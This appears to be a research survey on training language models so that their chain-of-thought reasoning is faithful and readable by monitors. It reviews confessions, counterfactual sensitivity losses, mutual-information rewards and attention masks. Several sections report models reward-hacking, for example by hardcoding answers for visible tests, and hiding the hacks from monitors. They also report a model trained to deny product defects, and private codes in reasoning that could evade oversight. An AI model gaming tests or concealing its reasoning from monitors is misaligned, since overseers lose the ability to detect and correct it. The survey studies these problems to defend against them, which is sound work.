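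OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* trains a model to write a separate report after its answer and gives it an incentive to admit there that it cut corners. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI added this step to 25% of GPT-5's reinforcement learning. OpenAI says that most failed confessions happen because the model was confused or didn't notice its mistake. Confessions also work when the model answered without a chain of thought. They can reveal misbehaviour, but they can't have helped to produce the answer, because they come after it.

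Training on rewritten chains of thought may change how the model reaches its answer. Hase and Potts asked gpt-oss-120b how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment in the prompt marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model wrote little except that this was the correct answer. After training, it worked out that the pull would only double and wrote that the comment seemed wrong, but still answered "four times as much".

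The model seems to have learned a new procedure, in which it works out its own answer in writing and then decides whether to follow the hint, so the new text probably doesn't describe what it did before training. Verbalisation fine-tuning teaches the same pattern, because its examples begin with reasoning written without the hint. Researchers could test whether the model uses this procedure by deleting the sentences about the comment and letting it continue from there. If it then answered "twice as much" even with the comment still in the prompt, the hint would have been affecting the answer through the text.

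## Can training make the answer depend on the reasoning?

Training a model to name what drives its answer changes the written reasoning to fit the answer. Developers can also train the model so that its answer depends on the written reasoning, which doesn't require them to know in advance which factors matter. If the answer came only from the written reasoning, a professor's opinion could influence the answer only by changing that reasoning.

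FRODO, from *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul et al., 2024), was an early attempt to make answers depend on reasoning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) say it combines causal mediation analysis with a "counterfactual preference objective". Mediation analysis separates the part of an effect that passes through the reasoning from the part that bypasses it, as Zaman and Srivastava did with hints. A counterfactual objective compares how the model behaves when given its own reasoning with how it behaves when given different reasoning. Later methods produce the different reasoning by corrupting a step, deleting a step, or taking a chain from another attempt at the same question.

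### Breaking a step

*Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) introduces Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularisation, which breaks a step in the model's reasoning during training and penalises the model if its answer stays the same.

The model first solves a problem as usual. A small second model, the editor, then changes something the argument depends on, such as a plus sign. A verifier checks that the reasoning was valid before the edit and is invalid after it. If so, the model reads the question with the broken reasoning and has to answer straight away. The loss is

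loss = −log p(correct answer | P, C) − λ × D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P, C′)),

where P is the prompt, C the original reasoning, C′ the broken version and A the answer. The first term rewards correct answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is an answer's probability after the original reasoning and q its probability after the broken version. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The default value of λ is 0.5.

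Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives one of them a probability of 90% after the intact reasoning. If that probability is 85% after the edit, D is 0.01 and the second term barely changes the loss. If it drops to 10%, D is 1.76 and the second term lowers the loss by 0.88.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the new method, mainly for Llama-2-13B. Sensitivity is the share of correctly answered questions where breaking the reasoning changes the answer.

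| Task | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, new method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 22.4% | 85.1% | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 25.1% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 19.8% | 82.3% | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 28.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Natural Questions (with retrieved passages) | 18.3% | 34.9% | 42.1% | 41.7% |

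On PubMedQA, harmless rewording left the answer unchanged 86% of the time, up from 66%, so the models didn't simply learn to react to any edit. Their sensitivity also carried over to kinds of edit that weren't in their training. A model trained with altered arithmetic signs changed its answer 71% of the time when a comparison in the reasoning was wrong, compared with 12% for a model given ordinary training.

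But the test measures nearly the same thing that training rewards. Both the loss and the score depend on whether the answer changes when the reasoning is broken, not on whether it changes to the answer the broken reasoning implies. A model that guessed whenever it noticed a broken step would do well on both.

### What the formal guarantee assumes

Akter and colleagues state a theorem that a large enough λ forces a model to rely on its reasoning instead of on shortcuts. The theorem requires shortcuts to be causally unconnected to the edits, and a related theorem requires the edits to change steps that cause the answer. This second condition assumes much of what researchers want to find out. People checked 200 chains from each dataset and found that the targeted words were genuine causes 85% of the time on GSM8K, 78% on HotpotQA and 71% on PubMedQA. On GSM8K, sensitivity was 89% when the edit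 changed a genuine cause and 47% when it changed something irrelevant. Akter and colleagues treat the theory as a guide, not a guarantee in practice.

They also prove that if an imperfect verifier accepts a share q of the edits, and those edits change the answer probabilities by μ on average, the average training signal is q × μ. With q = 0.6 and μ = 1.5, the signal is 0.9. This measures the training pressure on the model, but doesn't show that the model ends up using its reasoning.

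Even perfect edits would show only that the written reasoning is necessary for the answer, not that it includes everything that influenced the answer. In the earlier toy case, the reasoning eliminated all but two options, and a hint it didn't mention decided between them. Breaking the elimination step can change the answer, so the model passes the test even though the hint still influences its choice.

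### Deleting a step

Basu and Chakraborty propose a simpler reward that needs no editor or verifier. During reinforcement learning, software deletes a random reasoning step, then rewards the model if its answer changes and takes away reward if it stays the same.

The researchers tested the method only in a pilot, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 problems from GSM8K. The average reward was −0.14, compared with −0.34 for training on correct answers alone. However, they didn't measure whether individual steps had become more necessary after training, so the pilot doesn't show that the method works. They say larger experiments with this measurement are needed.

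A second version adds what Basu and Chakraborty call a formal stability guarantee. It requires the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities with and without a step to stay above −0.05. This divergence is never negative, so every model meets the requirement. The measured value was 0.0000035, so deleting a step had almost no effect on the answer probabilities. This is a bad sign, because the method is meant to increase that effect.

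Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also use necessary steps in training. In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they remove the unnecessary steps from chains of thought and fine-tune models on what remains, but they do this to save tokens.

### When the answer should not follow the text

An example from Akter and colleagues shows what can go wrong when training rewards sensitivity. A broken step in a GSM8K solution reads "20 + 8 = 12", presumably with a plus sign in place of a minus. The ordinary model still answers 12, while the model trained for sensitivity answers 28. Akter and colleagues take this as proof that the trained model depends on its reasoning. But 12 is both the right answer and the result written in the broken step. The ordinary model may have ignored the text, copied its last number, or recognised from the question that the sign was wrong.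 The loss penalises the model equally in all three cases.

A careful reader of the working would also correct the sign. GPT-OSS-20B openly corrected most of the errors that Kang and colleagues inserted. Sensitivity training prevents such corrections by making the model answer immediately after the broken text. A fairer version would let the model continue writing and penalise it only for returning to the original answer without a written correction. The answer could then depend on the text without the model having to repeat every mistake in it.

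The training seems to do little harm on ordinary problems, where accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. But when a model makes a mistake in its reasoning, training it to follow that reasoning may make it more likely to give a wrong answer. Basu and Chakraborty found weak evidence of a related problem. They showed 11 models their own reasoning with a wrong conclusion attached and asked the models whether they agreed. Models whose answers depended more on individual steps tended to agree more often (correlation 0.53), but with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.09).

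Rewarding a model for changing its answer when a reasoning step is deleted has a similar drawback, because it discourages useful checks. A model that checks its result by another method may keep its answer after the deletion and so miss the reward.

### Scoring an answer under other chains

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, avoid damaged reasoning altogether. They reward a chain for making the model's output more predictable than the prompt alone does. In the notation used earlier, they maximise the conditional mutual information

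I(A;C|P) = H(A|P) − H(A|P,C),

where A is now the whole output, which may be a program or a paragraph.

Reinforcement learning often samples a group of responses to each prompt, so the software can score each output under its own chain and under the others in the group. For response i in a group of n, the reward is

rᵢ = (1/Lᵢ) × [ln p(aᵢ | P, cᵢ) − ln((1/n) × Σₖ p(aᵢ | P, cₖ))],

where cᵢ is the chain, aᵢ the output and Lᵢ the output's length in tokens. The sum runs over all n chains, including the response's own.

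In an invented example, a model writes three responses to the question about Pope Urban II, each with a one-token answer. After a chain that argues for (A), the model gives (A) a probability of 0.9 and (C) 0.1. After one that argues for (C), it gives (A) 0.1 and (C) 0.9. After the third, which says only that the question is hard, it gives each 0.5.

| Chain | Answer | Probability after its own chain | Average over the three chains | Reward |
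|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for (A) | (A) | 0.9 | (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 | ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59 |
| Argues for (C) | (C) | 0.9 | (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 | ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59 |
| Says the question is hard | (C) | 0.5 | (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 | ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 |

The vague chain gets a reward of 0 because (C) is no more likely after it than after the average chain. If all three chains had argued for (C) and the model had given it a probability of 0.9 after each, all three rewards would be 0. The method therefore does little to change the model on questions where it always gives the same output.

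A chain can also earn the full reward without mentioning what caused the answer. Suppose a model follows the professor and answers (C) in half of its attempts, and always writes the argument about trade routes in those attempts. That argument predicts (C) very well, although it never mentions the professor.

Anwar and colleagues describe a related limit for monitors. Let Y be the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats. The mutual information then splits into two parts:

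I(A;C|P) = I(Y;C|P) + I(A;C|Y,P).

Only the first part helps the monitor, and training could raise the second instead. Reading the chain provably improves even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y;C|P)), with information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the chain carries 0.02 nats about cheating, the gain is at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points.

They first used the mutual-information reward to protect reasoning during other training. The researchers trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks that allowed cheating, such as mathematics problems where the grader accepted any negative number. On two of these tasks, the models learned to write genuine-looking reasoning before a cheating answer even when nothing penalised suspicious text. Adding a reward for passing a monitor made this problem worse on all three. Also adding the mutual-information reward reduced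 cheating and kept the monitor more accurate, although the effect was weaker for translating mathematics into the proof language Lean.

### The least informative chains and private meanings

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward its own stage of training. This stage doesn't reward correct answers, and it doesn't use a monitor or labels for bad behaviour.

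A model could raise its average reward by making already clear chains even clearer. To prevent this, the researchers cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile. In a group of eight, roughly the best two chains get the same capped reward, so training concentrates on the others.

Another way for a model to raise its reward is to invent a code. It might begin a chain with "To begin" when it is about to cheat and with "Let's start" when it isn't. The chain would then predict the output, but a reader wouldn't know how. To discourage this, the researchers limit how far the output probabilities after a given chain can move from those of the original model. They measure the change by the χ² divergence,

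χ² = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability,

summed over the possible outputs. If the original model cheats 10% of the time after a certain chain and the trained one does so 90% of the time, χ² is 0.8²/0.1 + 0.8²/0.9 = 7.1. The main experiments allowed an average between 0.4 and 1, so giving old phrases new meanings is costly. The model can still choose which chains to write.

### Repairing damaged reasoning

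Anwar and colleagues tested whether this stage could repair reasoning that other training had made less useful. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains on science questions. A judge rated the chains for legibility and coverage (whether they contained all the reasoning behind the answer). The shortening lowered the combined score on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair stage then recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, which neither stage had used, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

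The second experiment was on programming. The model saw two tests that its program had to pass, while the researchers kept a third hidden. They started from a Qwen model that had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed the full set, and to keep this hacking out of its reasoning. Before the new stage, a monitor that read only the chain of thought detected 1.4% of the hacks. Afterwards, it detected 37.4% and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the other programs.

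| Training | Programs that hack | Correct programs | Hacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| No cap on high rewards | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| No cost for changed meanings | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer chains instead | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

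The monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks. Without the cap or the limit on changed meanings, it detected more hacks, but the models wrote fewer correct programs and caused more false alarms.

One task was to convert degrees to radians, with visible tests for 90 and 60 degrees. Before the new stage, the model explained the general formula and then wrote a program that returned stored answers for those two inputs. Afterwards, one version of the model wrote the same kind of program but stated in its reasoning that it would handle only these two cases, and the monitor flagged it.

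### Longer chains and copied answers

Longer chains alone are unlikely to explain why the monitor detected more hacks in the programming test. The average chain grew from 53 to 237 tokens, but in the control in the last row of the table, chains averaged 233 tokens and the monitor detected only 3.9% of the hacks. When the researchers compared only chains of 61 to 150 tokens, detection was 2.1% before the new stage and 32.0% after it. For the shortened science reasoning, however, rewarding length worked about as well as the new method, so that recovery may have come mostly from writing more.

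A model could also earn the reward by copying its answer into the chain. After training, 35% of the programming chains contained copied output. Removing the copied passages lowered the monitor's detection rate of hacks only from 37.4% to 35.6%. Among chains that never contained copies, the monitor detected 27.3% of hacks, still far above 1.4%.

The reward is nearly the same for chains that reason and chains that contain only the answer. On 50 science prompts, the trained model's ordinary chains received 97% as much reward as answer-only chains, and reasoning followed by the answer received slightly more than either. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the model keeps reasoning out of habit from its earlier training, perhaps strengthened by the limit on changed meanings.

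Those habits may weaken if a model learns how its reward works, and it may then copy its answer into its reasoning far more often. In the earlier study, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% with an ordinary prompt to 55%. Estimated mutual information also rose by 26%, though the researchers don't consider that increase meaningful. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of chains.

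### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

A model that hides its hacks can become more predictable in two ways. It can keep hacking but describe the hacks in its reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. Or it can stop hacking and write ordinary reasoning followed by a correct program, which they call replacement. The mutual-information reward doesn't favour either. Which one happens depends partly on what the original model tends to do. If it almost never describes a hack openly, training may shift it more easily towards honest solutions.

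To find out which had happened, they had the original model and the trained one write programs from each other's reasoning.

| Who wrote the reasoning | Who wrote the program | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 12.0% |
| Original model | Trained model | 10.8% |
| Trained model | Original model | 47.6% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 48.2% |

The original model wrote correct programs about as often as the trained one when it was given the trained model's reasoning. The improvement therefore came mostly from changes in the reasoning rather than in how the model used it. Swapping one model's reasoning for the other's changed the success rate fourfold, so the programs depend heavily on the reasoning.

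The remaining hacks were partly revealed. Detection rose by a similar amount on problems where both models hacked, so the trained model had not just kept the hacks that were easiest to catch.

Both effects also appeared in a customer-service test. GPT-OSS-120B had learned from artificial documents to deny product defects and to hide this from a monitor. The new stage reduced denials from 56% to 25% of the cases with a defect and raised the share of denials that the monitor caught from 40% to 93%.

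Replacement is useful if the aim is to stop cheating, but the new text reveals little about why the original model cheated. To understand that, a developer would need to study the model as it was before this training.

### Better predictions without more influence

Anwar and colleagues also used early answering to measure how much the reasoning influenced the output, comparing the probability of a given outcome after part of the chain with its probability after the full chain. On programming, this measure rose about sixfold. The share of programs that did what the reasoning said, as assessed by a separate judge, rose from 7% to 79%. The monitor detected 65 of the 88 hacks in which the program matched the reasoning, but only 6 of the 56 in which it didn't.

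On three sets of potentially harmful requests, the measured influence did not rise, but monitors became better at predicting, from part of the reasoning, whether the answer would be safe. On HarmBench, one monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, while the average chain became shorter. On StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, it rose by about 5 percentage points.

The improvement seems to come from fewer misleading plans. Before training, the reasoning that preceded a safe answer on HarmBench often contained a plan to comply with the harmful request. The share of partial chains with such a plan fell from 69% to 24% on HarmBench, and by less on the other two sets (from 51% to 44% and from 64% to 59%). After training, the reasoning predicted the answer better, but the answer did not depend on it any more than before.

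The evidence that the shortened science reasoning had more influence on the answer is also weak. The share of chains with at least one passage that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points rose from 37% to between 41% and 42%, well within the margin of error. The two models that had learned to hide what they were doing showed the clearest gains in influence.

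## Can attention limits or outside solvers force the answer through the text?

The training rewards described so far discourage a model from ignoring its written reasoning, but the model can still attend to the prompt when it answers. Other designs restrict what the answering step can use. The strictest pass the written reasoning to separate software, which computes the answer without the question. Looser designs remove or hide the question while the model answers, some of them only during training. In all these designs, the model reads the prompt before it writes its reasoning, so a hint in the prompt can still influence that reasoning.

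### Letting a program compute the answer

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Faithful CoT. A language model breaks a question into smaller ones in English and writes code for each, and a solver, which is ordinary software, runs the code. If 2 cars join 3 others in a car park, the model writes Python that stores both numbers and adds them, and the Python interpreter returns 5. For other tasks, the solver is a planner for a kitchen robot, or a set of rules about families, such as that a daughter's son is a grandson.

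The solver never receives the question, so the prompt can affect the answer only through the code. OpenAI's Codex model was also more accurate with this method than with an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten sets of questions, six of which are shown here.

| Questions | Ordinary chain of thought | Faithful CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 42.1% | 47.2% |
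| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Family relationships | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| StrategyQA (combining facts) | 72.5% | 63.0% |

Much of the gain came from exact execution. When Codex had to state the result of its own code instead of having the code executed, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 percentage points.

A solver helps less on StrategyQA, which includes questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. The solver can compare the two densities, but the model has to supply them. Codex also had to write in Datalog, a logic language that was probably rare in its training data, and 29% of the StrategyQA errors that Lyu and colleagues examined were syntax errors.

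The guarantee covers only the code. The solver ignores the English comments around it, and the main experiments didn't require the comments to match the code, so they could still mislead someone who reads nothing else. Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't explain how the model gets from the question to the code.

The code can also be wrong. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives a problem in which three girls have $400 between them. Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha, so Carmen has $100. One generated program subtracted 25 from the total for Samantha but only 50 for Daisy, who has $75 more than Carmen. That would give Carmen about $108. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system, claims faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. But the faulty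 program is still faithful in the sense used here, because it shows where the $108 came from, and a reader can find the mistake in it.

A program that returns an answer the model has already chosen is a bigger problem. In the question about Pope Urban II, the model could follow the professor, write a line of code that sets the answer to (C), and let the solver return it. The prompt in *Once Upon an Input* (2025), another system that answers questions by writing programs, includes an instruction not to write code that just returns the answer. A reader would notice a line that sets the answer to (C), but might miss the problem in a program that derives (C) from a selective set of facts about trade routes.

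Human reviewers rated over 90% of the reasoning chains behind Faithful CoT's correct answers fully correct on mathematics, but only 66.7% on StrategyQA. One chain reached the right answer about Alexander the Great and Karachi after stating that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. The solver makes the answer follow from the stated facts, but it doesn't check whether those facts are true or show why the model wrote them.

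### Answering parts of the question separately

Many questions are hard to turn into code. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) kept the reasoning in English but had the model answer parts of the question in separate contexts. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes two subquestions, asking when each band formed. It then answers each one without seeing the original question, giving 1996 and 2004. Finally, it rereads the original question with these dates and answers yes.

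If the original question includes a user's opinion, the model doesn't see that opinion while it looks up the dates. The experiment compared this method with one in which the model writes and answers the subquestions in a single context. The model had the same base as Claude 1.3, and the results are averages over four sets of questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an added mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
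|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions alone made the answer depend more on the text, but it also made the model more likely to follow the user's suggestion. Only answering each subquestion in a separate context reduced the suggestion's influence, and this removed about two-thirds of the accuracy that a chain of thought had added. One reason may be that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

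The remaining 9.2-point loss is unsurprising, because the model still sees the suggestion when it gives its final answer, so the suggestion can influence that answer directly. The model also sees it when deciding which subquestions to ask. Separate contexts reduced the suggestion's influence, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the reasoning mention it.

### Removing the question before the answer

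In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have a model read a question and write its reasoning. They then delete the question, so the same model has to answer from the reasoning alone. A process is "Markovian" if its next step depends only on its current state, which here is the reasoning text.

A model can't do this well without practice, because ordinary reasoning text often assumes that the reader has the question. Reinforcement learning therefore rewards text from which the model can predict the correct answer:

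reward = ln p(A | C) − ln p₀(A | C₀).

Here A is the correct answer, C is the text from the model in training, and p₀ and C₀ are the probabilities and text of an untrained copy. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 after C and 0.2 after C₀, the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. A penalty keeps the model's writing close to that of the untrained copy, which discourages the model from writing in a private code.

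Before the training, Llama 3.1 8B listed the 15 numbers it had to add and stated a wrong total. Afterwards, it kept a running sum, writing 6 + 89 = 95, then 95 + 38 = 133, and so on.

To measure the cost, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but let it keep the question.

| Questions | Answer from question and text | Answer from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 63.3% | 57.1% |
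| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| Average | 70.2% | 66.6% |

The average loss of 3.6 points comes almost entirely from MMLU and GSM8K. On MMLU, the text could have at most 150 tokens, which may be too few to hold everything the model needs from a long exam question.

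Viteri and colleagues also damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting tokens. The model without the question lost more accuracy than the model with it on every dataset except addition. The difference was 25 points on ARC-Challenge and 4 on MMLU. They treat this as evidence that the model without the question relies more on its text, but the design makes this result likely, because a model that still has the question can use it to make up for missing text.

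Testing whether other models can use the reasoning tells us more about what the text contains. Llama's reasoning on GSM8K also helped Mistral, Phi and the much weaker GPT-2 predict the answers. GPT-2 is unlikely to decode a sophisticated code, so the useful content was probably in plain language. But that content could have included the answer itself, which any model can copy.

A length limit can't prevent such copying when the answer is a single letter or number. Viteri and colleagues instead argue that a model can't solve a hard problem while reading the question, so it has to use the text to work out the answer. They acknowledge that the model could choose an answer first and write reasoning to support it. This is a real possibility on easy questions, since probes can often predict a model's answer before it starts to write.

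### Hiding the question with an attention mask

Deleting the question changes the hidden states at every later position, because the model must reread its reasoning without the question. An attention mask avoids this by leaving the question in place and preventing only the answer tokens from attending to it. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train the model to work with such a mask, then apply it.

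Attention gives each earlier position a score, z, and converts the scores into weights proportional to eᶻ. The mask sets

zᵢⱼ = −∞ for every answer position i and question position j,

in every layer. The weight is then 0, so no information passes directly from the question to the answer.

The training uses four versions of each example.

1. In the ordinary version, the model learns to write both the reasoning and the answer.
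2. The second version keeps the question but supplies reasoning that leads to a different answer, which the model has to give.
3. Another adds a sentence to the question saying that an MIT professor favours a wrong option. The reasoning and the correct answer stay the same.
4. The last version removes the question and keeps the reasoning and answer.

In versions 2 to 4, the model trains only on the answer, so it learns to follow the supplied reasoning without learning to write misleading arguments.

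Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge separate the effect of the training from that of the mask.

| Version | Accuracy | Answers that change when dots replace the reasoning | Answers that change when only the question changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |
| Training only | 88.8% | 14.0% | 18.8% |
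| Mask only | 84.4% | 56.0% | 2.8% |
| Both | 86.8% | 62.4% | 0.8% |

Once the models had trained for the mask, applying it left average accuracy unchanged at 74.9% across all 12 combinations of model and question set. On one question set, the full method took 4.6 seconds per question, compared with 3.1 for the original model.

The large changes in the last two columns are partly a result of the test's design. When the question is hidden and the reasoning is replaced with dots, the model sees little besides the answer options, so its answer is bound to change often. These columns confirm that the mask works, but they are weak evidence about whether the reasoning is faithful.

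The mask also leaves part of the input visible. The answer options stay unmasked because the model has to choose one of them. For true-or-false questions, Wang and colleagues hide only 80% of the question's tokens, so that the rest can identify the statement the model has to judge.

A less obvious gap is that the answer tokens can still attend to the hidden states of the reasoning tokens. The model computed these states while it could attend to the question, so they may contain information about the question that the words don't express. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and count such information as passing through the reasoning. But a human reader sees only the words, so any influence from that information stays hidden.

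Their own results suggest that this happens. In one test on StrategyQA, they hid the whole question from the answer tokens, then replaced the question while keeping the reasoning text the same. The answer changed 65% of the time. If the answer depended only on the reasoning text, the two answers would be independent draws from the same probabilities, and with only "true" and "false" as options, they would differ at most half the time. The new question therefore probably reached the answer through the hidden states. This makes sense for true-or-false questions, where the same facts can support either answer depending on what the question asks. On ARC-Challenge, where the options are informative, changing the question had almost no effect.

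Masking the question from the answer also can't stop the model from computing over meaningless tokens, as described earlier. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used attention masks to study how meaningless filler helps Qwen3-235B multiply four-digit numbers. When the filler was a counting sequence, preventing its tokens from attending to each other reduced accuracy more than hiding the question from them. This suggests that the model uses results from earlier filler positions at later ones.

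Deleting the question would close this gap, because the model would have to recompute the hidden states from the words alone. When Wang and colleagues tried it, accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 85.6%, about a point lower than with the mask. Replacing the question still changed the answer in 18% of cases, even though the model could no longer read it. The replacement may have come with different answer options, so this measure may not isolate the direct route.

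### Measuring the direct route

A mask can also measure how much a model uses the direct route. Jia and colleagues compare the model's answer probabilities with and without a mask, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D from the previous section:

KL-DE = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)),

KL-Nec = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)).

A faithful model should score low on KL-DE, which measures the direct effect of the prompt, and high on KL-Nec, which measures how necessary the reasoning is. Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 90%. Hiding the prompt lowers this to 50%, while hiding the reasoning lowers it only to 85%. KL-DE is 0.37 and KL-Nec is 0.01, which suggests that the model answers mostly from the prompt.

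A second pair of measures uses gradients, which describe how much a small change in an input would affect the output. For each token t, gₜ is the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token's input numbers. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total, and Grad-Nec is the share of the reasoning:

Grad-DE = Σ gₜ over the prompt / Σ gₜ over all tokens,

Grad-Nec = Σ gₜ over the reasoning / Σ gₜ over all tokens.

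If the gradients add up to 3 over the prompt, 6 over the reasoning and 1 over the answer, Grad-DE is 0.3 and Grad-Nec is 0.6.

They checked these measures on GPQA science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four leading language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so a good measure should rate Qwen as more faithful. Both gradient measures did, and so did their measure of sufficiency, a separate model's uncertainty about the answer. KL-Nec wrongly rated DeepSeek as clearly more faithful, because hiding the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less.

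This may be because a model can follow the professor's hint from the prompt alone, even if it would have openly discussed the professor in its reasoning. Hiding that reasoning then has little effect on the answer, so KL-Nec scores an honest acknowledgement of the hint as unnecessary.

KL-DE has a different weakness. After reinforcement learning, models are often almost certain of their answers, and the divergence between two such sets of probabilities can be unstable. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradients. But their check compares only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. The gradient measures also add up values over all tokens, so a longer chain of thought may score better just because it has more tokens.

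### Blocking the direct route during training

Jia and colleagues use the same idea to train models. They leave the reward unchanged, and the model writes its responses with full access to the prompt. They intervene in one of four ways, only during the calculation of updates to the model's weights.

An **update mask** sets the attention scores between answer and prompt positions to −∞, as in CASE, but only during the weight update. The model has to make its rewarded answers more probable without attending directly to the prompt. A drawback is that the update uses different calculations from those that produced the answer.

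**Gradient mask.** To avoid that mismatch, this method leaves the scores as they are but prevents training from strengthening the connection. Each score becomes

z̃ᵢⱼ = sg(Gᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ) + (1 − Gᵢⱼ) zᵢⱼ,

where Gᵢⱼ is 1 if i is an answer position and j a prompt position, and 0 otherwise. The function sg, for "stop gradient", returns its input unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant.

**CoT Gradient.** Here, only the positions of the reasoning text can directly change the model's weights. A layer normally multiplies its inputs X by weights W and adds a constant b. The method splits this into

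Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b,

where m is 1 at reasoning positions and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies each position by its value of m. The output is the same as before, but W can learn only from the first term. Training therefore concentrates on making the reasoning positions useful for the answer.

**FACT**, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training, makes the prompt less reliable. It adds a small disturbance to the prompt's hidden states, in the direction that harms the model's performance most:

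δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to δ),

where ε sets the size. The model then has to perform well despite the disturbance, which makes shortcuts from the prompt less useful.

Both masks use a lot of memory because they rule out the efficient software that developers normally use for attention. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the masks need memory for 100 million pairs of positions in every layer. CoT Gradient and FACT don't have this problem.

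With all four methods, the finished model can still attend to the prompt as usual. The methods are meant to make it less likely to use the direct route, whereas CASE blocks part of that route every time the model answers.

### Hacks and hints that became visible

Jia and colleagues first trained a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters on arithmetic. Each problem came with a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under ordinary training, the model's reasoning seldom mentioned the guess. All four interventions made it do so substantially more often. With CoT Gradient, the model also solved more of the problems where the professor was wrong, so it had partly stopped relying on the guess.

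The mention rate is a weak measure here, because it counts any chain that contains the guessed number. When the professor is right, a model that simply does the sum will usually write that number too. Another test is more convincing. The researchers changed the guess either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far each change moved the answer probabilities. They combined the two effects into

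(effect in reasoning − effect in prompt) / (effect in reasoning + effect in prompt).

If the effects are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the prompt has more influence. The score became increasingly negative under ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and both masks, so the answer depended more on the number in the reasoning than it did under ordinary training. FACT's results were less consistent.

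In the second experiment, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. Every version of the 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Many of its programs were lookup tables that returned stored answers for the visible tests' inputs.

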